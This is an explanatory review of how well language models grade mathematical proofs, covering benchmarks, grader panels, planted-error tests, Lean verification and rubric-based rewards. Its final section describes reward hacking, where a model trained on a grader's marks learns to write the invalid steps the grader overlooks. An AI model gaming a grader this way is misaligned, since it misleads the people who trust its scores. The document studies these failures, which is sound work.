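A machine grader takes a problem and a solution and returns a mark. Researchers may also give it a correct reference solution and a rubric. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all four inputs and had it mark proofs of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. The IMO marks each proof from 0 to 7. The researchers' guidelines give 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for some relevant results and 0 for none.

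A simpler grader, which only compares final answers with known ones, agreed with people on 791 of 800 answers. A proof has no such answer key, and an error could be in any line.

To test the proof grader, experts marked 840 proofs, 60 from each of 14 models. The machine's average mark for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and at 0.93 on the 30 harder ones, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Across 170 systems that Google had built while preparing for the contest, the correlation was 0.87.

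### Averages and single marks

A grader can rank models well and still mark individual proofs badly, because errors on different proofs partly cancel in an average. Suppose the models' true averages have a standard deviation of S marks, and the machine's error on a single proof has a standard deviation of E. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between averages over n proofs is

r = S / √(S² + E²/n)

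On the easier problems, the experts' averages ranged from 12% to 89% of the available marks, which gives a standard deviation (S) of about 1.6 marks. A grader whose errors on single proofs had a standard deviation (E) of 3 marks, nearly half the scale, would still reach a correlation of 0.95 with marks averaged over 30 proofs. The same grader would reach only 0.71 on single proofs if their true marks also had a standard deviation of 3. Giving every proof one mark too many would not change the correlation, because a constant bias doesn't affect it.

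The 0.96 is therefore good evidence that the machine can tell a strong model from a weak one, but little evidence that it can tell a sound proof from a flawed one. When Luong and colleagues compared individual marks, the most common mix-up was between "incorrect" and "partial", which does little harm because both are failing grades. They also found more serious errors, where the grader sometimes missed a high-level logical mistake or marked down a correct proof that took an unusual route. They recommend that people confirm individual marks.

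A harder test used 1,000 proofs and gave the graders neither a reference solution nor guidelines. The graders had to choose among four categories of roughly equal size, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Five models from 2025 chose the experts' category for 44% to 54% of the proofs.

### Marking the same proof five times

Some of the error in a single mark is random, because a language model can give the same proof different marks on different attempts. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with human marks on 90 proofs. Marks from a single attempt by a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model had a correlation of 0.56 with the human marks, and averaging five attempts per proof raised the correlation to 0.73.

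These two figures show roughly how much more averaging could help. If ρ is the correlation between two draws, the mean of k draws should correlate with the human marks at

r_k = r₁ √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Setting r₁ to 0.563 and r₅ to 0.726 gives a ρ of about 0.5, so about half the variance in single marks was noise that changed from draw to draw. Ten draws would raise the correlation to 0.76, and more draws could not raise it beyond about 0.79. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 90 proofs. A stronger grader, OpenAI's o3, gained less from repetition. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) found that taking the median of five draws cut o3's average error from 0.98 marks to 0.93.

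Averaging repeated grades doesn't remove errors that the grader makes every time. Some of the attempts that Mahdavi and colleagues had to grade contained no mathematics, only the problem statement copied repeatedly for tens of thousands of characters. Nemotron gave these 7 out of 7 on all five draws, and in one case described the attempt as "a complete, rigorous synthetic geometry proof". If agreement between draws were used to measure confidence, these wrong grades would be trusted more than most.

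The researchers had planned to average Nemotron's marks with those of two versions of Gemini, a combination that correlated with the human marks at 0.80. But if both Geminis gave an empty attempt 0, Nemotron's mark alone would raise the average above 2. The 90 test proofs had not revealed this problem because none was empty. The researchers added a rule that uses only the newer Gemini's mark when Nemotron's is the highest and at least four above the lowest. The rule applied to 53 of 7,199 attempts. It also lowered the correlation on the 90 proofs to 0.77, which the researchers accepted.

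### Failed proofs that the graders passed

University-level proofs are a better test of whether graders notice subtle faults, because current models get much of this material right. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote proofs for 272 problems at late-undergraduate and early-graduate level. Forty-eight experts with graduate training marked the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark, and seven machine graders marked the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of them.

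The table shows three of the graders, with misses as a share of the proofs that the experts failed and false alarms as a share of those they passed. Readers can calculate the kappas and the last two false-alarm rates from the published figures.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Misses | False alarms | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 0.56 |
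| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 0.28 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because it wrongly failed many proofs and wrongly passed many others. GPT-5.2 Pro matched the experts best across the widest range of topics, but it still passed 38% of the proofs they failed. Llama passed three-quarters of the proofs the experts failed. It agreed with the experts on about 74% of all proofs, not much more than the 67.7% it would have reached by passing every proof.

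Whether the models marked too high or too low depended on the topic. In combinatorics, Llama's marks were on average 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts allowed solutions to skip routine steps in standard integrals, while the models penalised the omission. Mathematicians similarly disagree about what a proof may leave out. A stricter prompt would improve the marking in combinatorics but worsen it in complex analysis.

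Many of the failed proofs came close to passing. In analysis, models often wrote a well-organised proof with one or two fatal gaps, such as confusing pointwise with uniform convergence. A sequence of functions converges pointwise if its values converge at each point separately, and uniformly if they converge everywhere at a common rate. A theorem that requires uniform convergence can give a false result when the convergence is only pointwise, but the sentence that applies the theorem looks the same in both cases.

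### Requiring every grader to agree

Olympiad graders also fail most on marks near the pass line. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used the same 1,000 proofs as Luong and colleagues but gave the graders a reference solution. A proof passed if it scored at least 6.

On a sample of 200 proofs, a grader that failed every proof would have agreed with the experts 71.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 84% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 86% and GPT-OSS-120B 87.5%, with kappas from about 0.65 to 0.72. The order means little because GPT-OSS ranged from 83% to 87.5% over four runs and fell behind DeepSeek on the full set. The graders differed more in cost, with GPT-OSS marking the 200 proofs for 32 cents and Opus for $32.45. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, two people agreed on about 90% of pass-or-fail decisions, though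 on a different set of proofs.

Grayzel then ran three inexpensive models on all 1,000 proofs and combined their verdicts. The experts had failed 659 of them and passed 341. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Grader or rule | Failed proofs that it passed | Sound proofs that it failed | Share of its passes that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 16 | 36% |
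| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 38 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 64 | 19% |
| Pass if at least two pass it | 107 | 30 | 26% |
| Pass only if all three pass it | 45 | 76 | 15% |

Requiring all graders to pass a proof, rather than a majority, cut wrong passes by more than half but failed more than twice as many sound proofs. Overall agreement with the experts was nearly the same under the two rules, at 87.9% and 86.3%. The same trade-off appeared on a different set of 435 proofs, although Gemma, the worst single grader on the first set, was the best on this one.

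Of the 310 unanimous passes, 45 (about one in seven) were wrong, but most of these were narrow misjudgements. The experts had given 32 of the 45 proofs a 4 or a 5, and the other 13 a 3 or below. The graders could only answer 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a grader that would have chosen 5 had to either pass the proof or give it a 1 or lower.

The 32 are still a concern for anyone looking for flawed solutions. The dataset has roughly equal numbers of proofs in each of its four categories, so about 160 must have scored 4 or 5. The panel therefore passed about a fifth of the proofs just below the pass mark but under 3% of the weaker ones. This difference may also help explain why the miss rates in *QEDBENCH* were so much higher. A nearly complete proof with one bad step is harder for a grader to reject than one that stops halfway, and it is much more like the flawed correct solutions that error analysis needs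 to find.

The three graders are also less independent than they look. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have passed only about 3 of the 659 failed proofs, but they passed 45. Part of the excess comes from proofs just below the pass mark, which any grader would be inclined to pass. Some may come from mistakes by the experts. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 mark 40 disputed proofs without seeing either verdict, and it agreed with the experts on 22 and with the panel on 18. Its decisions often depended on one technical question, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Another grader can't settle that kind of question because it is a dispute about standards.

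### Finding the faulty step

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the faulty steps in a solution instead of giving it a pass or fail, which doesn't identify the invalid step. Their main test set has 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. Each solution has about nine steps, and people had labelled about four of them as wrong. The score is a balanced F1, which combines the share of faulty steps flagged with the share of sound steps not flagged.

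GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100 on its own and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. About 82% of the steps Opus flagged were faulty, but it found only 62.5% of the faulty steps. A single GPT-OSS-120B scored 69 at best, but three copies working together reached 82.3. Each copy first listed faults on its own. The copies then took turns debating the lists, directed by a moderator that could see the arguments but not the problem or the solution.

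Most of the gain came from searching for faults three times, and less came from discussion. Across six panels, pooling every flag captured most of the improvement, and in two panels it beat discussion. Majority voting did much worse, finding only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps, because graders rarely flagged exactly the same step. Grayzel's unanimity rule works like pooling because it passes a proof only when every grader does, so a single objection can fail it. When graders tend to miss faults, one objection should be enough to prompt a second look.

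The score counts only whether a grader picked the right step, so a grader could earn full credit for a mistaken reason. Some indirect evidence suggests that the reasons are useful. Wang and colleagues had a model make 64 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. The jury flagged 877 of these attempts, and the model retried each one. It succeeded 71.2% of the time when told only which steps were flagged and 76.2% when also told what was wrong and how serious it was.

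In the same experiment, the jury found at least a minor fault in 505 (about a third) of the 1,536 traces that had reached the right answer. Nobody checked these flags, and the traces averaged 154 steps, so wrongly flagging 0.26% of sound steps would be enough to flag a third of flawless traces. The jury found far more faults when the answer was wrong (4.9 per trace, compared with 1.0 when it was right), so the flags do contain information about quality, but we can't yet use them to estimate how many right answers depend on an invalid step.

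### What a reference solution and a rubric add

Ma and colleagues measured how a marking scheme and a reference solution affect the accuracy of machine grading. Experts marked 435 proofs written by three models, using a separate marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the schemes from reference solutions, and the experts treated them as a guide rather than a checklist. The researchers then gave machine graders the same scheme, the reference solution, both or neither. The table shows the average error in marks out of 7 and, in brackets, the average amount by which the machine overmarked.

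| Grader | Both | Scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.68 (+0.92) |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 (+0.30) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.71 (+1.03) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 2.11 (+1.50) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 (+0.73) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 2.84 (+2.58) |

The marking scheme helped every grader more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme improved only o3's grading, perhaps because the scheme already listed the solution's main steps. With both, o3 came within one mark of the experts' score on 76.5% of proofs, compared with 87.5% for two experts marking the same proof.

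Without the marking scheme or the reference solution, o3 was too generous to bad work and too hard on good work. It gave about 1.7 marks too many to proofs that the experts had marked from 0 to 2. To proofs marked from 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 marks fewer than it did with the scheme and reference. A list of the steps a full proof needs lets a grader see how far an attempt got, while a grader without one can mistake several pages of correct but trivial algebra for progress.

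*QEDBENCH*, by contrast, seems to show that rubrics hardly matter. Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Pro grade with two different rubrics, and its grades correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under one and 0.67 under the other. They conclude that the model's own standard of correctness largely overrides its instructions.

But this experiment compared two rubrics that were both specific to the problem, and experts had revised both to match their own standards. The main difference was that one penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. If few proofs relied on such theorems, a grader that followed both rubrics exactly would give nearly the same marks under each. The result therefore shows that one extra restriction changed little. Having a rubric could still be much better than having none, which this experiment did not test.

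Ma and colleagues also swapped marking schemes, replacing the experts' scheme with one written by the same model or a different one, but in their case accuracy fell. A new scheme may divide the 7 marks differently. If the experts' scheme gives 2 marks for a lemma and the new one gives 4, the machine's mark will differ by 2 even when the machine judges the lemma correctly. Part of the benefit in the table above must therefore come from sharing the experts' conventions, not from better mathematics. Pass-or-fail decisions depend less on such conventions, which fits Grayzel's good results with a reference solution but no problem-specific marking scheme.

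Telling a model to grade strictly or leniently mostly moves its marks down or up. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six models mark about 28 students' discrete mathematics exams, first with a strict prompt and then with a lenient one. The lenient prompt brought every model's marks closer to the human marks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error on the exam total fell from 12.7 marks to 8.0. However, the correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so the lenient marks ranked the students less well. With so few exams, either correlation could easily be off by 0.2 or more.

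#### Grading without a reference

A grader's performance without a reference solution matters most on new research problems, where models are most useful and no such solution exists. Leaving out the reference seems to reduce accuracy more for weaker graders. Grayzel reports that Naik and colleagues, in a 2026 study of grading without references, found inexpensive graders about 10% less accurate than leading ones. With references, Grayzel found no such gap, probably because a weak model can compare a proof with a correct one even if it could never have found the correct one itself.

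Strong models need a reference solution less. GPT-5.4 reached its score of 83.9 on faulty steps without one, although o3 and GPT-5 both made much larger errors without one when awarding partial marks. A reference can also bias a grader against a correct proof that looks nothing like it.

### What else sways a grader

Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs that their best grader had trouble marking and found that it overmarked about as often as it undermarked. It gave too much credit to proofs that followed the layout of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when the central claim was false. It also treated some fatal errors as small gaps in explanation. When it undermarked, it deducted marks twice for one fault or penalised an early misstep in a proof that was otherwise correct.

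Gonzalez and colleagues found that marks from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick correlated weakly with the amount of LaTeX, the code used to typeset mathematics (about 0.17 and 0.16 respectively), but found no such link for GPT-5.2 Pro. Correlations of 0.16 to 0.17 account for only about 3% of the variation in marks, so formatting can't explain most of Llama's leniency.

Researchers also worry that models favour their own work. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro overmarked its own proofs by 1.42 marks and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, and slightly undermarked o3's. But DeepSeek-R1 overmarked Gemini's proofs by 0.96, almost as much as its own, and o3 overmarked Gemini's proofs while undermarking its own. Something about Gemini's proofs, perhaps a confident style, seems to have misled all three graders. In *QEDBENCH*, graders' preference for their own model family was at most 0.033 on a scale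 from 0 to 1, after allowing for proof quality and grader strictness. Self-preference is therefore probably a smaller problem than the faults that every grader overlooks.

### When most proofs are sound

Most of Grayzel's proofs were failures, unlike most of a capable model's correct answers. The table therefore applies the two panels' error rates to sets with different proportions of flawed proofs. A flag here means the panel failed the proof.

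| Proofs that are flawed | Unanimous panel: passes that are wrong | Unanimous panel: flags that are right | Majority panel: passes that are wrong | Majority panel: flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% (as tested) | 15% | 89% | 26% | 95% |
| 10% | 1% | 32% | 2% | 51% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 8% | 0.4% | 16% |

The flags become less reliable as flawed proofs become rarer. If 2% of proofs were flawed, more than nine in ten of the unanimous panel's flags would be on sound proofs. Few of its passes would be wrong, but mainly because so few proofs were flawed to begin with, since passing every proof unread would be wrong only 2% of the time.

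The best rule therefore depends on how the grades will be used. Someone collecting sound proofs can use the unanimous panel and discard everything it flags, though this loses about 22% of the good ones. Someone estimating how often a model reasons badly can't just count flags, because the unanimous panel would flag about 24% of the proofs even if only 2% were flawed. They would need experts to check some of both the flagged and the passed proofs, as Ren and colleagues did for hacks.

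The table probably overstates the graders' accuracy, because it uses the same detection rate for every set. A strong model's mistake is more likely to be a single bad step in a nearly complete proof, which is the kind of flawed proof the panel passed most often. If the unanimous panel missed a fifth of the flaws in a set where 10% of proofs were flawed, only 29% of its flags would be right, and about 2.8% of its passes would be wrong.

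## Tests with planted errors and machine-checked proofs

The error rates that Grayzel and others measured for machine graders are accurate only if the experts' marks are right. Experts often disagree about the logic of a proof, so some of the graders' apparent errors may be the experts'. Researchers can get more reliable marks by asking people about one step at a time, or by planting an error at a known place in a correct proof. For some proofs, a computer can check every step.

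### Finding the first wrong step

PRM800K was one of the first large collections of human labels on individual reasoning steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions written by a language model. For the first 5% or so, people labelled several alternative continuations at each step. For the rest, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), the researchers used the step grader they were training to choose the most convincing solutions with wrong answers. This meant people didn't have to label obvious failures, but it left few solutions with right answers. PRM800K can therefore help test whether graders notice errors, as in the earlier comparison where detection fell when the answer was right, but it can't show how often solutions with right answers contain an error.

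The researchers accepted only labellers who agreed with a set of trusted labels at least 75% of the time. That threshold is low for judging whole solutions, because even a labeller who was right about 95% of steps, with independent mistakes, would label every step of an eleven-step solution correctly only 57% of the time.

*ProcessBench* (2024) asks a grader to name the earliest wrong step in a solution, or to confirm that there is none. Asking for the earliest avoids ambiguity about later steps. If a solution states that 6 × 7 = 48 and then adds 10 to get 58, the addition is valid but its result is wrong. Two careful people could label the addition differently, but they should agree that the multiplication is the first error.

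Half of the 3,400 solutions in *ProcessBench* have right answers. Human annotators found a wrong step in 521 of these 1,700.

| Problem set | Right answers | With a wrong step | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share of right answers with flawed solutions rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions. This could happen even if models were no more likely to reach a right answer by invalid steps on hard problems than on easy ones. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by invalid steps on 10% of both easy and hard problems, and by valid steps on 60% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones. Flawed solutions would then make up 14% of its right answers on easy problems and 50% on hard ones.

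The first models tested as graders on *ProcessBench* are long out of date. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, found errors about as well as GPT-4o but less well than o1-mini. Models trained to grade steps often did worse than general models on the harder problems. In more recent results from Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100 at listing the faulty steps in competition solutions.

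### Errors matched to a marking scheme

Annotators can still miss an error in a solution that a model wrote. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They chose a target mark at random and edited the solution so that it would earn that mark under the problem's marking scheme. Errors in fundamental steps lost more marks because later steps depended on them.

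The resulting 48 solutions contain 71 planted errors: 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications. Six solutions seem to have no planted error. Two experts independently marked each solution from 0 to 7, then agreed on a mark for each.

Before that discussion, the two experts gave identical marks to 58% of the solutions and were within one mark on 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. Planting an error determines where the fault is, but people can still disagree about how many marks to deduct for it.

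None of the 20 models that Ospanov and colleagues tested did as well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest agreement with the consensus marks, with a kappa of 0.69. The test used only 48 solutions to six problems, so the order of the best few models is uncertain.

The models probably fell further short than these two kappas suggest. Quadratic weighted kappa is

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference in marks) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

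The root-mean-square difference between the two experts was 1.09 marks, so the numerator is about 1.19. The models' published scores imply that the consensus marks had a standard deviation of about 2.3. If each expert's marks varied that much, the denominator would be 2 × 2.3² = 10.6 and kappa would be 0.89. Weighting each disagreement by its size instead of its square would give a kappa of about 0.76, so the experts' figure may use a different formula from the models'. The root-mean-square difference doesn't depend on the weighting, and the best model's was 1.76 marks.

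### How the marking scheme changed the marks

Ospanov and colleagues ran each grader with the reference solution and marking scheme, and again with neither. The table shows results for seven of the models, using the average of 16 attempts at marking each solution. A positive bias means the model gave too many marks.

| Grader | Kappa with both | Kappa with neither | Bias with both | Bias with neither |
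| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | +0.44 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.52 | +0.23 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | +0.98 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | +1.50 | −0.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 | +1.92 | −0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.28 | +2.92 | +1.04 |

The extra material helped the stronger graders, and no model scored above 0.53 without it. But it made the three lowest-ranked graders worse, mainly by making them far too generous. An appendix describes the opposite effect, with graders becoming lenient when the scheme is missing, but this contradicts the paper's definition of bias.

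One of the paper's case studies suggests how a marking scheme can mislead a weak grader. The solution deserved 0 because it joined cities by a rule unrelated to the one in the problem. Without the scheme, Qwen3-8B identified this error and gave the solution 0.85 marks on average. With the scheme, it gave 5.75, awarding marks for properties of the network that it had previously rejected. The planted solution still had a passage for each item on the scheme, and the grader seems to have given credit for each passage without checking whether it was true.

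The error in that case was conceptual and affected everything after it. A single mark for a whole solution can't show which planted errors a grader missed, so it can't show whether graders miss errors like this more often than, say, misapplied theorems. Since the researchers know where they put each error, they could ask graders to name the faulty line and count the misses by type. They would need more solutions, because eight computational slips are too few to give a reliable rate.

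### Making a case for every mark

Ospanov and colleagues also tried to improve the grading without retraining the models. Their method, MABGrader, has a model write a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair a defence is from 1 to 5, which the program rescales to run from 0 to 1. Because these ratings vary, the program collects 16 of them and uses a rule from the theory of slot-machine gambling to decide which mark to examine next. After rating every mark once, it picks the mark g with the highest value of

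μ_g + c √(2 ln t / N_g)

Here μ_g is the average rating so far for that mark, N_g is the number of times the program has tried it, and t is the current round number. The second term favours marks with few ratings, and c, which the researchers set to 0.25, controls how strongly.

Suppose that in the first eight rounds the defence of 7 gets the top rating of 1, the defence of 3 gets 0.75, and the rest get 0.5 or less. The program tries 7 again and the rating is 0.5, so the average for 7 falls to 0.75. In round ten, 7 scores 0.75 + 0.38 and 3 scores 0.75 + 0.54, so the program returns to 3.

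The next table compares this method with a majority vote of 16 attempts using the instructions from ProofGrader, Ma and colleagues' grader.

| Model | Kappa, majority vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, majority vote | Bias, MABGrader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
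| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

Ospanov and colleagues report a 26.4% improvement in kappa, the average of the four models' relative gains. The best of the four gained nothing, and averaging its 16 marks under a different prompt had already given 0.69. The other three had given marks that were much too high, and much of their gain probably came from having to consider low marks. The researchers also chose the value of c by testing DeepSeek on the same 48 solutions, which may have slightly inflated the results. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't yet help with new research problems.

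### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant errors in sound proofs, but a solution that reaches a correct conclusion through flawed reasoning may never have contained a proof. The earlier proof shows that n² + n, or n(n + 1), is even because one of two consecutive numbers must be even. A researcher could plant an error by changing the reason to "because n is even", and restoring that phrase would repair the proof. The model in Yuan and colleagues' audit only generalised from three correct calculations, so its solution contained no proof to restore.

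A grader with a reference solution could find the planted error by looking for the line that differs. This wouldn't work on the second solution, which differs from the reference everywhere. But without a reference, a planted error may be harder to notice than a natural one, because the text around it is correct and well organised. A grader could therefore score high on planted errors and low on natural ones, or the reverse.

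GPT-5's marks suggest that the difference between planted errors and model-written proofs matters. Ma and colleagues found that on model-written proofs, it overmarked by 1.03 without a marking scheme or reference solution and by only 0.30 with both. On the planted errors, it undermarked by 0.63 without this help and overmarked by 0.98 with it. The same kind of help therefore lowered its marks in one test and raised them in the other. This may be because an edited copy of the official solution seems to satisfy most of the scheme, whereas a weak attempt visibly lacks the required steps. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as how many marks the solutions deserved, which affects the comparison because a grader can't undermark a proof that deserves 0.

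Results may also depend on who plants the errors. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in 200 solutions, repeatedly criticising and revising its own work. On matching sets of 48 USAMO solutions, graders' kappas were about 0.07 higher for Claude's errors than for human-made ones. Claude's errors may have been easier to spot, but the difference could also come from the reference marks, which were Claude's target marks for its own set and the experts' consensus for the other.

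Planted errors can closely resemble some natural flaws. In the triangle trace that Barez and colleagues describe, the model writes 16 for the hypotenuse and then uses the correct value, 13. A researcher could produce the same page by changing one number in a sound solution. Giving that page to a grader would test whether the grader notices the contradiction. It would not show where the model got the 13 in the original trace, because in the planted version the researcher wrote the 16 and no hidden calculation was needed.

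A test made almost entirely of flawed solutions also can't measure false alarms well. Only six solutions seem to have no planted error, and a grader that passed all six could still plausibly have a true false-alarm rate above a third.

### How Lean checks a proof

A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language without anyone judging how convincing it is. The most popular such language among mathematicians is Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes as a programming language and proof assistant. Its library, Mathlib, contains a large body of mathematics that Lean has verified. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks every inference against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any inference breaks them. Taylor reports that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now have their papers checked this way.

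Weber's mathematicians disagreed about whether a student could go from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n" without mentioning the theorem about primes. Lean prevents this kind of dispute because it would require the student to use the theorem and prove that 3 is prime.

Lean checks only what someone writes in it. It can confirm by its own arithmetic that 16/64 = 1/4, even if the pupil who proposed the equation found it by cancelling the 6s. To make Lean reject the pupil's method, someone would have to write the method as a step, such as a claim that cancelling a shared digit never changes a fraction's value.

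### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing an unreleased model's results on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, including by repairing proofs and correcting statements.

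About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three that were withdrawn did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, but the withdrawals are little evidence of how much the checking helped. All three came from one error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so that error was likely to occur in an unchecked manuscript even if checking had no effect.

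When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved, apart from the small risk of a fault in Lean itself, which has had at least one bug of this kind. Readers still have to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they care about. Xena gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem if the formal statement doesn't require positive numbers. Lean accepts that statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it because it is false. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the condition were n < 0 instead of n ≥ 3, no natural number would meet it, and Lean would accept a trivial proof that has no bearing on Fermat's problem.

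Checking the statement can take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom could prove the theorem from them.

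Some code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code covers only other results. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the main result, but a reader who saw only that the manuscript came with Lean code could easily assume it had.

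Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He got the code to run on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

#### The written argument and the search behind it

Even when the formal statement matches the theorem, the formal proof can differ from the written one. Suppose a manuscript contains an invalid step and the model works around it while writing the Lean version. Lean will accept the formal proof, and the theorem is true, but the manuscript is still a flawed correct solution. Recording every place where the Lean proof departs from the manuscript would help with error analysis. Some departures would only fill in routine details, but others would show where the written argument fails.

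The order in which a model writes the two versions also matters. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how the company produced an earlier set of results in August 2026. A model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. Those proofs show that the results are correct, but the model wrote them after the search had ended, so they don't record how it found the arguments.

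OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions ten published summaries of the model's reasoning for the October manuscripts. A summary can leave out failed attempts or the fact that a key idea came from a remembered paper. A model that remembered a lemma and one that worked it out could write identical Lean proofs, and Lean would accept both.

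## What happens when models are trained on rubric grades

When researchers train a model on a machine grader's marks, the grader's mistakes can affect the model's later solutions as well as the marks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. If the grader overlooks some kind of invalid step, the model can get higher rewards by writing that kind of step more often.

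A grader can also be tested by having it pick the best of several finished solutions. This is a much milder test than training, where the model keeps adapting to the grader's marks. Ma and colleagues had their grader choose among 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts gave the chosen proofs an average of 4.14 marks out of 7. Graders that could only pass or fail a proof chose worse ones, because their grades didn't distinguish adequate proofs from perfect ones.

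### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan and colleagues built a "rubric reward model" in three steps. First, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem. Its instructions required criteria that fit any valid method and describe actions a marker can observe, which ruled out "rigor". They gave Gemini an example rubric for proving that four points form a square, with one point for stating a strategy, six for establishing the necessary properties and three for drawing the conclusion. Showing only that the four sides are equal doesn't earn full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus. The rubrics also targeted flaws that annotators had found in correct solutions, for instance by requiring an explicit link between steps.

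Gemini then scored solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics. Some solutions came from the small model and others from Gemini itself, which supplied more good ones.

In the third step, the researchers trained a copy of the small model Qwen3-4B to reproduce Gemini's scores. For a predicted score s and a Gemini score t, its reward was

1 − |s − t| / 10

so predicting 7 where Gemini had given 10 earned 0.7.

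They could now train another copy of Qwen3-4B to solve about 9,000 problems, using the predicted score as its reward. A comparison model trained with the same settings received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

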